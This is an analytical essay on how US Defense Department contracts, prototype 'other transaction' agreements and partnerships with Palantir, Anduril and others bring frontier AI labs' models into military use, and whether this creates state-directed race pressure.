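# Defense contracts and procurement as a state channel of race pressure on US frontier AI labs

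## Commercial racing, state-directed racing and how to tell them apart

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (DoD) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said the agreements were meant to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for combat, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025).

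The four companies were already racing one another for customers and investors. Their new customer, the US government, sees itself in a race with China and has legal powers that commercial customers lack. Do such contracts turn a race between companies into one that the state directs, and how could anyone tell?

### Two kinds of racing

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States that means the four companies above plus Meta, which got no award in July 2025. (DoD has also used the name Department of War since September of that year.)

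Race pressure is the push to develop or deploy AI sooner than one otherwise would because a rival may get there first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains how it works between companies. When several companies are building a similar system, speed is worth more to each because another might finish first. Each therefore has reason to spend less on responsible development, the work of keeping the risk of harm low. The argument assumes only that a dollar spent on this work adds less speed than a dollar spent elsewhere, though it may still add some. In the worst case, a "race to the bottom", the companies cut this spending so far that winning is barely worthwhile, even counting the winner's head start in data, talent and customers who find it hard to switch.

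*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a race respond to the size of the risk, their own taste for risk or their position. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development, where the unsafe route was faster and paid more but could end badly. According to the title, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. This is weak evidence about labs, because pairs of people playing an idealised game are very different from a company's board. If the finding does carry over, a government buyer that gives several rivals equal agreements and lets each see how the others are doing can add to race pressure by making a lab feel behind, without telling it to hurry.

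Commercial racing is driven by customers, investors and rival companies. In state-directed racing, a government sets the goals, terms or pace of development and can enforce them. American officials have urged the country to beat China at AI for years, but a lab can agree and change nothing. The urging becomes direction once a lab faces consequences for ignoring it. The state channel is the route by which the government's wishes reach the lab, which here means buying and the powers that come with being the buyer.

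Observers disagree about whether the real AI race is between countries or companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US–China race began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who profit from it, and that the actual race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) is between companies mostly based in the United States. It also quotes journalists who recalled that every one of their background conversations with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. Both accounts can be right, since labs can compete with each other while their buyers are thinking about China. Defense contracts are one way the two races could become connected.

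### Customer, sponsor, director

The state can play a small or a very large part in the race.

Where the state has the least influence, it buys what already exists. When CDAO announced the July agreements, it was also giving the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US military operations, access to the latest commercial models through an Army online workspace. The labs had built those models for everybody, and the models would presumably have been much the same if the commands had never used them.

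A sponsor pays for something that would not otherwise be built. Anthropic described its July award as a two-year agreement to work out with DoD where AI could help most and then develop "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a narrower body of material, and neither the data nor the prototypes would exist without DoD. Anthropic sells the underlying general model to businesses everywhere, so DoD's sponsorship covers only the prototypes.

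A state acting as director sets the goal and the pace and can compel others to keep to them. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it, took land for its sites and decided who could know what. DuPont, a private firm, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, but it was building what the Army had ordered, so the presence of companies does not show that the state is only a customer.

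Few people expect the US to repeat the Manhattan Project for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats that project as the most closed form a national project can take, and judges a state-run AI equivalent very unlikely because it would cost too much, invite lawsuits and demand capacity that the American state lacks. It rates a partnership in which the companies keep making money as more likely. But a government could direct frontier AI development without buying any shares in the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a state project that monopolized the necessary computing power would effectively ban frontier training anywhere else, even if the companies stayed private. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* remarks that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains,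 and this is one reason why.

The roles of customer, sponsor and director are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. The same agency can be a customer in one contract and a sponsor in the next. It can also hold a director's powers for years without using them, and a lab that knows about those powers may still behave differently because of them.

### Five questions

The obvious evidence of whether the state's money matters to a lab is the share of its revenue that comes from defense, measured in obligations (money the government has legally committed) rather than contract ceilings, which spending may never reach. A large share gives the government leverage over the lab, while a negligible one gives it very little, at least through money. If executives expect a small contract to lead to a much bigger one, that prospect can influence them long before the money arrives, and internal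 emails or investor documents would show this better than the accounts.

*Who decides how the model may be used?* Every lab has a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. The lab decides if a defense contract keeps that policy in force and the lab can detect breaches. If the contract permits any lawful use, the government decides, regardless of the lab's published policy. Practical arrangements matter about as much as the contract's wording, since a lab may be unable to see what users do with its model on a classified network that is cut off from the public internet. Anthropic and DoD fell out over this question in early 2026.

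*Can the lab refuse and lose only the sale?* Any supplier who turns down a customer loses the sale, which is ordinary commerce. Evidence of state direction would be penalties beyond that, such as other agencies cancelling their contracts, a formal finding that bars the lab's products from government work, or pressure on the lab's other customers to drop it. Evidence against it would be a lab that refused and kept doing business with the government, or a court that stopped the retaliation. Of the five questions, this one best distinguishes a customer from a director, because an ordinary customer who is refused does nothing more than take its business elsewhere.

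*Does the state decide what is built?* The answer depends on what the labs would not have built without DoD. Anthropic "custom built" its Claude Gov models for national security customers, which is some evidence of state influence. That evidence is stronger if such work also changes the lab's main models, through the skills it trains for, the researchers it reassigns or the requests it trains the models to refuse. An ordinary commercial model offered through a government login would be evidence against state influence.

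The hardest question to answer from outside is whether the government sets the pace. Good evidence would be a training run brought forward, or a safety test cut short, because of a government deadline rather than a competitor's launch. Contract dates are weak evidence by themselves. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's $200 million agreement, which DoD had announced before the other three, had an estimated completion date of July 2026, but that is a deadline for finishing prototypes, not for releasing OpenAI's next model. The government could also use its influence to slow the race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists government inspections and audits among the possible ways to calm a race between companies, and a government that used its contracts to require slower, better-tested releases would also be directing the race.

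The answers will sometimes conflict, so combining them into a score would be a mistake. A government might get all the terms of use it wants and still have no influence on when the next model comes out. It would then direct how the military uses AI, which is a serious power, but the race itself would still be commercial.

### Project Maven, 2018

Google's part in Project Maven shows where relations stood before 2024. DoD launched Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning, because analysts couldn't keep up with the volume. That September, Google won a role on an 18-month contract, which it held through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept (2018) called this an attempt to conceal the deal. Google told its staff that the work was worth $9 million, but SiliconANGLE (2018) cited internal emails that put it at $15 million, and executives hoped it would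 grow to $250 million a year. The press reported the deal in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Six days later, Google published a set of AI principles. It would not build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, but it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, complained that nobody could tell which weapons the phrase "principal purpose" covered.

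DoD was a customer in this case, or at most a small sponsor, judged by the five questions. Google was earning a trivial amount from the work but stood to earn significantly more. It withdrew, and press reports from the time mention no penalty from the government; Greene's division was then pursuing a far larger Pentagon cloud contract, worth billions. DoD also replaced Google easily. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a Google executive told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud service. The successor was Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter* recounts a later op-ed in which Greene argued that the protesters had misread the project. She wrote that Google's contract had explicitly excluded offensive targeting and that Maven took it on under the contractors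 who followed. If she is right, Google lost little by withdrawing, and its withdrawal removed a limit that the protesters would have wanted to keep.

The episode may not predict what would happen now. In 2018 DoD wanted image recognition, which other companies could supply. Only a handful can supply a frontier model, so a refusal now leaves the department with fewer alternatives and more reason to pressure the company that refused. Google has changed too. It dropped the weapons pledge in early 2025, and in April 2026 it signed a contract for classified work on the same day that more than 600 of its employees published a letter opposing it, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

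### Who buys, and why from companies

The Pentagon is made up of several buyers. CDAO buys for the whole department and signed the July 2025 agreements. The Army, Navy and Air Force also buy for themselves, while the combatant commands and the Secretary's own office often use what others have bought. Some intelligence agencies are part of DoD, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and drone imagery and ran much of Maven after Google left; the CIA is outside DoD. All of these organizations can buy from a lab directly or get its models through a contractor, as when Palantir put Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. DoD has also teamed up with the General Services Administration, the central purchasing agency for the civilian government, to get better prices by pooling their buying power. As a result, a lab in trouble with one department may find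 it harder to keep the others as customers.

These buyers cannot get a frontier model from a government laboratory, because no such laboratory has built one. Nuclear weapons and space exploration developed under the state, but Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, notes that commercial industry pays for most AI development and advances it for civilian uses, so DoD has to go to the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes Executive Order 14110, which required companies training large models to share their safety test results with the government, as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. The government had already overturned the order by the time the paper appeared in July 2025. With so little regulation in place, a contract was one of the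 few ways the government could ask a lab for anything specific.

Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of all sizes about DoD as a customer. Most of the obstacles he found came from the government. The firms liked the idea of working for DoD but disliked its contracts, which had fixed requirements and rules that no commercial customer would impose. He recommended using "other transactions" more often. These agreements are exempt from most standard procurement rules and let the two sides negotiate terms as they go. CDAO used such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

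## How the labs' models reached defense and intelligence users, 2024–2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta banned military use of their models, and Google still had its pledge not to build weapons. By February 2025, all three had removed or loosened those rules, and Anthropic had written exceptions to its own. Defense and intelligence agencies then got the models inside a contractor's software, through joint projects with a weapons maker, by downloading them, or directly from the labs. The route affected who held the contract, who could see what users did with the model, and who could switch it off.

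### How the labs rewrote their rules

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as "weapons development". OpenAI then rewrote the policies, dropping the general ban on military use but still telling users not to harm people or "develop or use weapons". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. In the changelog in *Usage policies* (2026), it described the January update only as making the rules "clearer" and adding "more service-specific guidance". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change two days after the rewrite. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

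Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the old rule had excluded military work altogether, while the new one emphasized obeying the law. Much military work is lawful, so that emphasis would not by itself exclude it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the new wording to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development "narrowly defined". The old ban may not have restrained much, though. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs, in custom ChatGPT bots, that military staff were already using the product for paperwork.

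OpenAI replaced the ban with internal review. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) described a formal process in which its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed use. By then it was working with DARPA, the US Agency for International Development and Los Alamos National Laboratory. An OpenAI update dated October 21, 2026, which takes effect a month later, makes this explicit by barring national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". Because the review is internal, outsiders can no longer check for themselves whether a deal is allowed, as they could under the ban.

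Anthropic kept its general usage policy and made exceptions by contract. By June 2024, it was letting selected government agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons stayed in place. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) also lists a ban on domestic surveillance, and says the company chooses agencies by considering their legal powers, their safeguards against misuse, the degree of democratic oversight they face and their willingness to keep talking to Anthropic.

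Agencies were using Claude more broadly than these published exceptions suggested. In February 2026, Anthropic listed "modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations" alongside intelligence analysis among the uses by DoD and other agencies. Operational planning is hard to describe as foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic had not necessarily broken its rules, since foreign intelligence is only an example on the exceptions page, which also allows the company to tailor each contract.

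Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, meaning that Meta publishes their trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Meta's policy for Llama forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", as quoted by NDTV. On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and for similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban stayed in force for everyone else.

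On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its weapons pledge and the rest of its list of AI it would not pursue, which had also covered surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google's *AI Principles*, a document version of the 2018 text, included the caveat that "this list may evolve". Google now promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks case by case. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the change, does not mention the list's removal. Three senators complained about this omission in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025). They asked Google to explain its reasons and disclose whether it was developing anything that could be considered a weapon.

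The companies talked about a race between countries, and the Biden White House encouraged these changes. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and Meta's policy chief, Clegg (2024), warned in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* that China and others were investing heavily "to leap ahead of the U.S." On October 24, 2024, the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on how the government should use AI. OpenAI welcomed it the same day as an opening for more security work, and Meta made its announcement eleven days later. But OpenAI had deleted its ban nine months before the memorandum, and Anthropic had made its exceptions at least four months before it. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that anyone had threatened them. They were making themselves eligible for a large customer, as commercial racing would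 predict, and each lab that changed its rules probably made it less embarrassing for the next to do the same.

### Claude inside Palantir's software

DoD sorts cloud systems by "impact level", and Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. A company needs accreditation from the Defense Information Systems Agency to host anything at that level, including an AI model, and few companies have it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), firms that had already mastered government contracting therefore had an advantage in the rush to bring AI into government.

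Anthropic reached defense and intelligence users first through Amazon Web Services and then through Palantir. By mid-2024, Amazon offered two Claude 3 models in its marketplace for the US intelligence community and in its separate cloud for government customers. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that intelligence and defense agencies could also use Claude 3 and 3.5 within Palantir's AI Platform, software that organizations use to work with their own data. Palantir hosts the platform in its Level 6 environment, which runs on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon's SageMaker service helps run the model.

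In this arrangement, the agency is Palantir's customer and Anthropic is one of Palantir's suppliers. The two companies did not disclose the price or terms of their agreement. According to Scientific American, Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, in late 2024, though Claude met them through Palantir's accreditation. The magazine also reports that Claude was, until recently, the only large language model publicly known to be working in that environment. This can be true at most of DoD's own networks, because Microsoft announced an isolated, top-secret version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in May 2024.

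Claude's best-known military use came about through Palantir. Project Maven, which Google left in 2019, had grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that brings together satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help commanders find and choose targets. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* reported, from people familiar with the system, that Claude was embedded in it and that planners had watched the pairing mature over the previous year. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in early 2026, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

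Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude is one part of a much larger targeting system, so it doesn't deserve all the credit or blame for what the system does. A source told Scientific American that Claude sits "on top" of existing software and has no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The magazine describes Claude's work as turning large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence. These summaries still matter a great deal if officers use them to decide what to strike, but how often officers have done so is classified.

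Anthropic told a court in 2026 that it could not monitor or control Claude once the model was running on these networks. DoD had by then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from covered federal systems and contracts. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a filing in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology" or change the model's behavior during operations. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports a later filing, which denied that the company had any visibility or "kill switch" after deployment and pointed out that DoD could test models beforehand. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems in wartime. But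 the admission was also awkward for a company that promoted its strict usage policies, since it meant Anthropic could not check whether military users were following them. Presumably only people at Palantir, Amazon and DoD could switch Claude off. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, but that would take much longer to have an effect.

DoD could also remove Claude from Maven while keeping the rest of the system. In March 2026, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, 2026) that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven because of new DoD guidance. The same month, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that DoD was making Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to expand the system across the military. Palantir's position therefore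 improved while Anthropic, its supplier, was being pushed out. Selling through a contractor gives a lab quick access to classified work, but the contractor keeps the customer if the lab is removed.

### Joint projects with Anduril

Anduril makes drones, sensors and Lattice, the software that connects them. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with OpenAI to improve systems that defend against drones. These systems have to detect an approaching aircraft, identify it and help an operator respond, often within seconds. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that the models could interpret incoming information faster than a person.

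Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had restated that its policies prohibited using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". OpenAI presented the Anduril work as defensive, and the targets were to be unmanned aircraft. But most people would consider a system that helps shoot down drones part of a weapon, and shooting down a drone destroys property. Suchman had predicted in January that the new policy would leave room for this sort of work.

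In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced a partnership to build headsets that show soldiers battlefield information and let them control drones and other equipment. The project combined Meta's work on virtual and augmented reality with Anduril's Lattice. The companies said private capital had paid for it, without taxpayer money. If so, the prospect of a military contract was enough to influence what they built, since they were designing the product for soldiers and hoped to sell it to the Army.

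In both cases, Anduril would naturally hold any contract with the military, with the lab as its technical partner. The companies published no price for either partnership, and did not say in their announcements who would see records of use or be able to disable a model in the field. OpenAI could cut off a model running in its own cloud, but a model on a device near the front, which may have no reliable connection, would be largely out of the lab's reach. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply DoD's classified networks, it ruled out putting its models on such devices because somebody could use them there for autonomous lethal weapons.

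### Llama, with little help from Meta

An agency can use Llama without a contract with Meta, because Meta publishes the model and a contractor can download it, train it further and run it on its own machines. In November 2024, Meta named fourteen companies that were bringing Llama to government, including Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Lockheed Martin. Any money an agency pays for such a service goes first to the contractor. Meta didn't state a value for the arrangement.

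Some of the uses Clegg described were routine, such as Oracle's work combining aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Others were closer to combat. Scale AI, a defense contractor that Meta had invested in, according to Fortune (2024), was fine-tuning Llama for planning operations and "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises, and used the model to write code.

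On premises like these, the contractor or the agency sees the prompts and controls whether the model keeps running. Meta can change its license or stop publishing new versions, but it can't retrieve a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The old ban could do little on its own. Days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had ignored it and used an earlier Llama to develop tools for China's military. Lockheed Martin had legal and reputational reasons to comply, so the ban mainly restrained the users Meta was most willing to serve. Lifting it for them removed a legal obstacle without reducing Meta's actual control.

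Open weights also reduce a government's power over the developer. If Meta fell out with DoD, the department could keep using the Llama models it had, and Meta would lose little revenue because it had been charging little or nothing for them. To get something from Meta, a government would have to ask for the next model or threaten some other part of its business. Llama is therefore a weak channel for state direction, at least while Meta keeps publishing models the military considers good enough.

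### Buying from the labs themselves

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025. It had trained them differently from its ordinary models, in ways that national security customers had asked for. For example, they refused less often when given classified material and were better at understanding intelligence documents and the languages important to agencies. Gizmodo reported that Claude Gov had a "High" authorization from FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, which allowed it to be used for sensitive government work. Some defense personnel came to prefer Claude Gov, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Scientific American.

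Anthropic sold Claude Gov under its own name, but the models ran on Amazon's infrastructure. In statements to the courts that covered its technology in general, the company said it had no visibility or kill switch once the Pentagon had deployed the technology. Selling directly gave Anthropic a closer relationship with the customer and more say over the product, but apparently no better view of what happened on a classified network.

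On June 2, 2025, OpenAI's head of federal partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said she was working on four projects involving the national laboratories, DoD, the intelligence community and the defense industry. The Washington Times (2025), which reported her remarks, called this an important shift for the company, though she gave few details. Two weeks later, the company introduced OpenAI for Government, which gathered its existing public-sector work under one name and included its new DoD agreement. xAI followed in July with Grok for Government, when it received its own DoD agreement. Both labs contracted directly with DoD. Neither explained at the time what it would be able to see on a classified network.

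OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models for classified work would run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operated and updated. The software includes classifiers, which check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and the company could terminate the contract if DoD broke its terms. OpenAI contrasted this approach with that of other labs that had "relied primarily on usage policies", which fits Anthropic's account of how little it could see.

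If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, a lab can supply classified networks and still keep some control over how its models are used. Outsiders cannot confirm that description. The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, which left the public to take the company's word. On-site staff also may not see every use, or feel able to stop one during a war.

Most DoD employees who used these models did so through GenAI.mil, a website the department opened in December 2025 to give staff access to commercial AI for unclassified work such as drafting documents and summarizing reports. The site first offered Google's Gemini, and DoD later added Grok and ChatGPT. By May 2026, DoD claimed 1.3 million users, out of roughly three million military, civilian and contractor personnel. This figure shows how quickly a department can spread a model by putting it on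 everyone's computer, but it is a poor measure of how much people relied on the site, since it could count someone who tried it once the same as a daily user.

GenAI.mil also gave DoD a stronger bargaining position with the labs than it had in the summer of 2025. DoD chooses which models the site offers, grants staff access and can remove a model without replacing the site. The labs operate the models and could presumably withdraw them, but staff can easily switch to a rival's model on the same site. This is still ordinary buying power, which large companies that offer their staff several chatbots also have.

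### The deals and their stated values

The dates below are announcement dates, except the first, which is the latest date the models could have become available. "Not disclosed" means the parties gave no price when they announced the deal.

| Date | Lab | Partner | Customer | Product | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2024 | Anthropic | Amazon Web Services | US intelligence community and other agencies | Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet | Not disclosed |
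| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Fourteen companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir | US national security agencies and contractors | Llama | Not disclosed |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic | Palantir, Amazon Web Services | US defense and intelligence agencies | Claude 3 and 3.5 in Palantir's AI Platform | Not disclosed |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Anduril | US military (intended) | Counter-drone systems | Not disclosed |
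| May 2025 | Meta | Anduril | US military (intended) | Headsets for soldiers | Not disclosed; privately funded |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Amazon Web Services | National security agencies | Claude Gov | Not disclosed |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | None | DoD | Prototypes, under OpenAI for Government | Up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | None | DoD | Prototypes | Up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Google | None | DoD | Prototypes | Up to $200 million |
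| July 2025 | xAI | None | DoD | Prototypes, alongside Grok for Government | Up to $200 million |
| December 2025 | Google; later xAI and OpenAI | None | DoD | Models on GenAI.mil | Not disclosed separately |

Only the four prototype agreements have a published value, and in each case it is a ceiling. The other prices are mostly commercial secrets. Palantir and Anthropic, for example, could choose to publish the terms of their agreement. Classification prevents the companies from disclosing other details, such as which agencies use Claude Gov and for which operations. If Anthropic's court filings are right, the company may not know those details itself.

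## How the $200 million prototype agreements work

DoD signed all four of its 2025 agreements with the labs as "other transactions", which are agreements other than standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, allows DoD to use them for prototypes. An other transaction binds both sides as a contract does, but it is exempt from most purchasing rules, so DoD and the company must negotiate many terms that would already be set in a standard contract.

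### Who qualifies

DoD can use this power only for a prototype project that is directly relevant to the work of its personnel or to its equipment. The legal definition of a prototype is broad, and includes a pilot of commercial technology for a defense purpose, "agile development activity" and a business process. A chatbot that drafts personnel reports or helps plan an air campaign could qualify.

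The project also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in it.
- Every significant participant, apart from the government, is a nontraditional contractor or a small business.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

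OpenAI can count as a "nontraditional" contractor despite its size because federal law defines the term by a company's accounting obligations. Broadly, it covers any company that has not held a DoD contract subject to the government's full cost accounting rules in the past year. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, classes OpenAI as a large business, records significant nontraditional participation in its agreement and lists no private funding. OpenAI therefore appears to have qualified as nontraditional, which would have exempted it from paying a third of the costs.

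A project's expected cost, including all options, determines how senior the approving official must be. For projects between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the project meets the conditions above and that an other transaction is essential to its success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must decide, and DoD must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days in advance. The four agreements, at $200 million each, did not require this notice, but a single agreement for the combined $800 million would have. There is no sign that DoD divided the work to avoid notifying Congress, since four rivals were unlikely to share one agreement.

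### What a standard contract would have required

DoD must normally hold a full and open competition for a standard contract or justify an exception, but section 4022 requires competition for prototypes only "to the maximum extent practicable". According to HigherGov, CDAO held a competition for these awards through a program solicitation (a call for proposals). HigherGov doesn't list the number of bidders, so it is hard to judge how competitive the process was.

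Large defense contractors often have to follow the Cost Accounting Standards, federal rules on how a company measures its costs and divides them among its contracts. The rules help auditors check that the government isn't paying for work done for other customers. They would be awkward for an AI lab, which would have to decide how much of the cost of training a model used by millions of people belongs to DoD. OpenAI did not have to make that decision, because its agreement is exempt from the standards. It is also a "fixed amount" agreement, in which the parties settle the payment in advance, whatever the work costs the lab.

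The section does not mention intellectual property. Standard defense contracts give the government rights to use software and technical data, and those rights generally grow with the share of development the government paid for. In an other transaction, the two sides can negotiate these rights. Who owns a version of Claude that Anthropic has fine-tuned on DoD data therefore depends on what Anthropic and DoD agreed.

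A lab's most valuable property is its models' weights, the parameters learned in training. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it would be "a big deal" if the labs had given DoD their weights, because the government could then do much more than use the models. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions.

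Other transactions also weaken auditing. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, can normally examine a company's records when an agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. But that right does not cover a company that has accepted no government audit clause in the previous year, so newcomers, the companies Congress most wanted to attract, are the most likely to escape an audit. DoD can also waive the right in the public interest if it first explains its reasons to Congress and the Comptroller General.

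### The case for speed and the case for oversight

DoD justifies these agreements by arguing that the standard rules keep commercial companies away. The AI firms in Bowne's survey agreed, and a lab with plenty of commercial customers has little reason to build a second accounting system for one small government project. Congress agreed too, and in 2017 it told the Secretary of Defense to set a preference for other transactions in suitable research and prototyping programs. When CDAO announced the July awards, it said they showed that DoD could buy "at the speed of emerging technology and operational necessity". DoD had reason to worry about its speed, because Task Force Lima, which it set up after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment.

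Critics worry that DoD is moving too quickly to vet the models properly. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four models for military use before making the awards. A defense official answered that DoD would assess their risks during the prototyping work, and declined to say more. Shanahan called this a missed opportunity. He was happy for staff to experiment with the models, but thought using them in operations required confidence from both the companies' tests and the government's. Khlaaf, the safety specialist who had criticized OpenAI's rewritten usage policy, said proper assessments usually take much longer than the timescale of these awards. She added that DoD had recently halved its office for operational testing.

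DoD's answer is reasonable for a real experiment, since a buyer uses a prototype to find out whether something works. Khlaaf herself accepted that some experimental projects may not need a full assessment beforehand. The answer is weaker if the prototype goes into everyday use without that assessment. The Intercept reported that by September 2026, tools developed from these prototypes were running across DoD's classified networks.

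Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between DoD and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her concern is more pressing for other transaction agreements, which leave more to negotiation than standard contracts do. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks the Biden administration's rules on AI risk were inadequate and that President Trump may weaken them further. If he does, the wording of each agreement will matter more.

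The public has trouble checking that wording. Outsiders obtain government records mainly through the Freedom of Information Act, but Section 4021, the broader law on other transactions, protects certain information from disclosure under that act for five years, according to the text on govinfo.

### From prototype to production

A small prototype agreement can lead to a much larger contract. If DoD chose a company competitively and the company completed its prototype successfully, DoD can award it a production contract without another competition. Since a December 2022 change to the law, DoD can do this even if it didn't mention production in its original call for proposals. The company also no longer has to meet any of the four conditions at the production stage.

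Section 4022 sets no upper limit on the value of the production contract. For a contract above $100 million, a senior official must find that using the section's power is essential to "critical national security objectives" and notify the defense committees. The official doesn't have to notify them until the power is used, so Congress gets no 30-day warning.

This gives a lab a strong reason to accept an agreement that pays little, because the lab gains a chance at production work for which outsiders may never be able to compete. The lab also has a reason to stay, since leaving before the prototype is finished could mean giving up that chance while three rivals keep theirs. This pressure comes from an ordinary business calculation, and DoD doesn't need to threaten anybody to create it. The strength of the pressure depends on how much production work the labs expect, which can't be determined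 from the agreements' published values.

DoD can also expand a project without moving to production. On February 27, 2026, it amended OpenAI's agreement to allow use across the military's classified networks. HigherGov's record, last changed on March 31, still listed the agreement as a prototype. The legal definition of a prototype is probably broad enough to cover this use, since it includes demonstrating "operational utility". As long as DoD treats such work as a prototype, it doesn't have to make the findings or give Congress the notice that a large production contract would require.

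An agreement may also allow DoD to give the prototype to another contractor as government equipment. If a lab accepted such a term, its work could end up in that contractor's system, much as Claude ended up in Palantir's.

### OpenAI's award in dollars

In June 2025, the Department of Defense announced that it had awarded OpenAI Public Sector LLC a fixed-amount prototype agreement valued at $200 million. The work covered "warfighting and enterprise domains", and the department estimated that it would finish in July 2026. OpenAI called the project a pilot program and listed administrative work first in its description.

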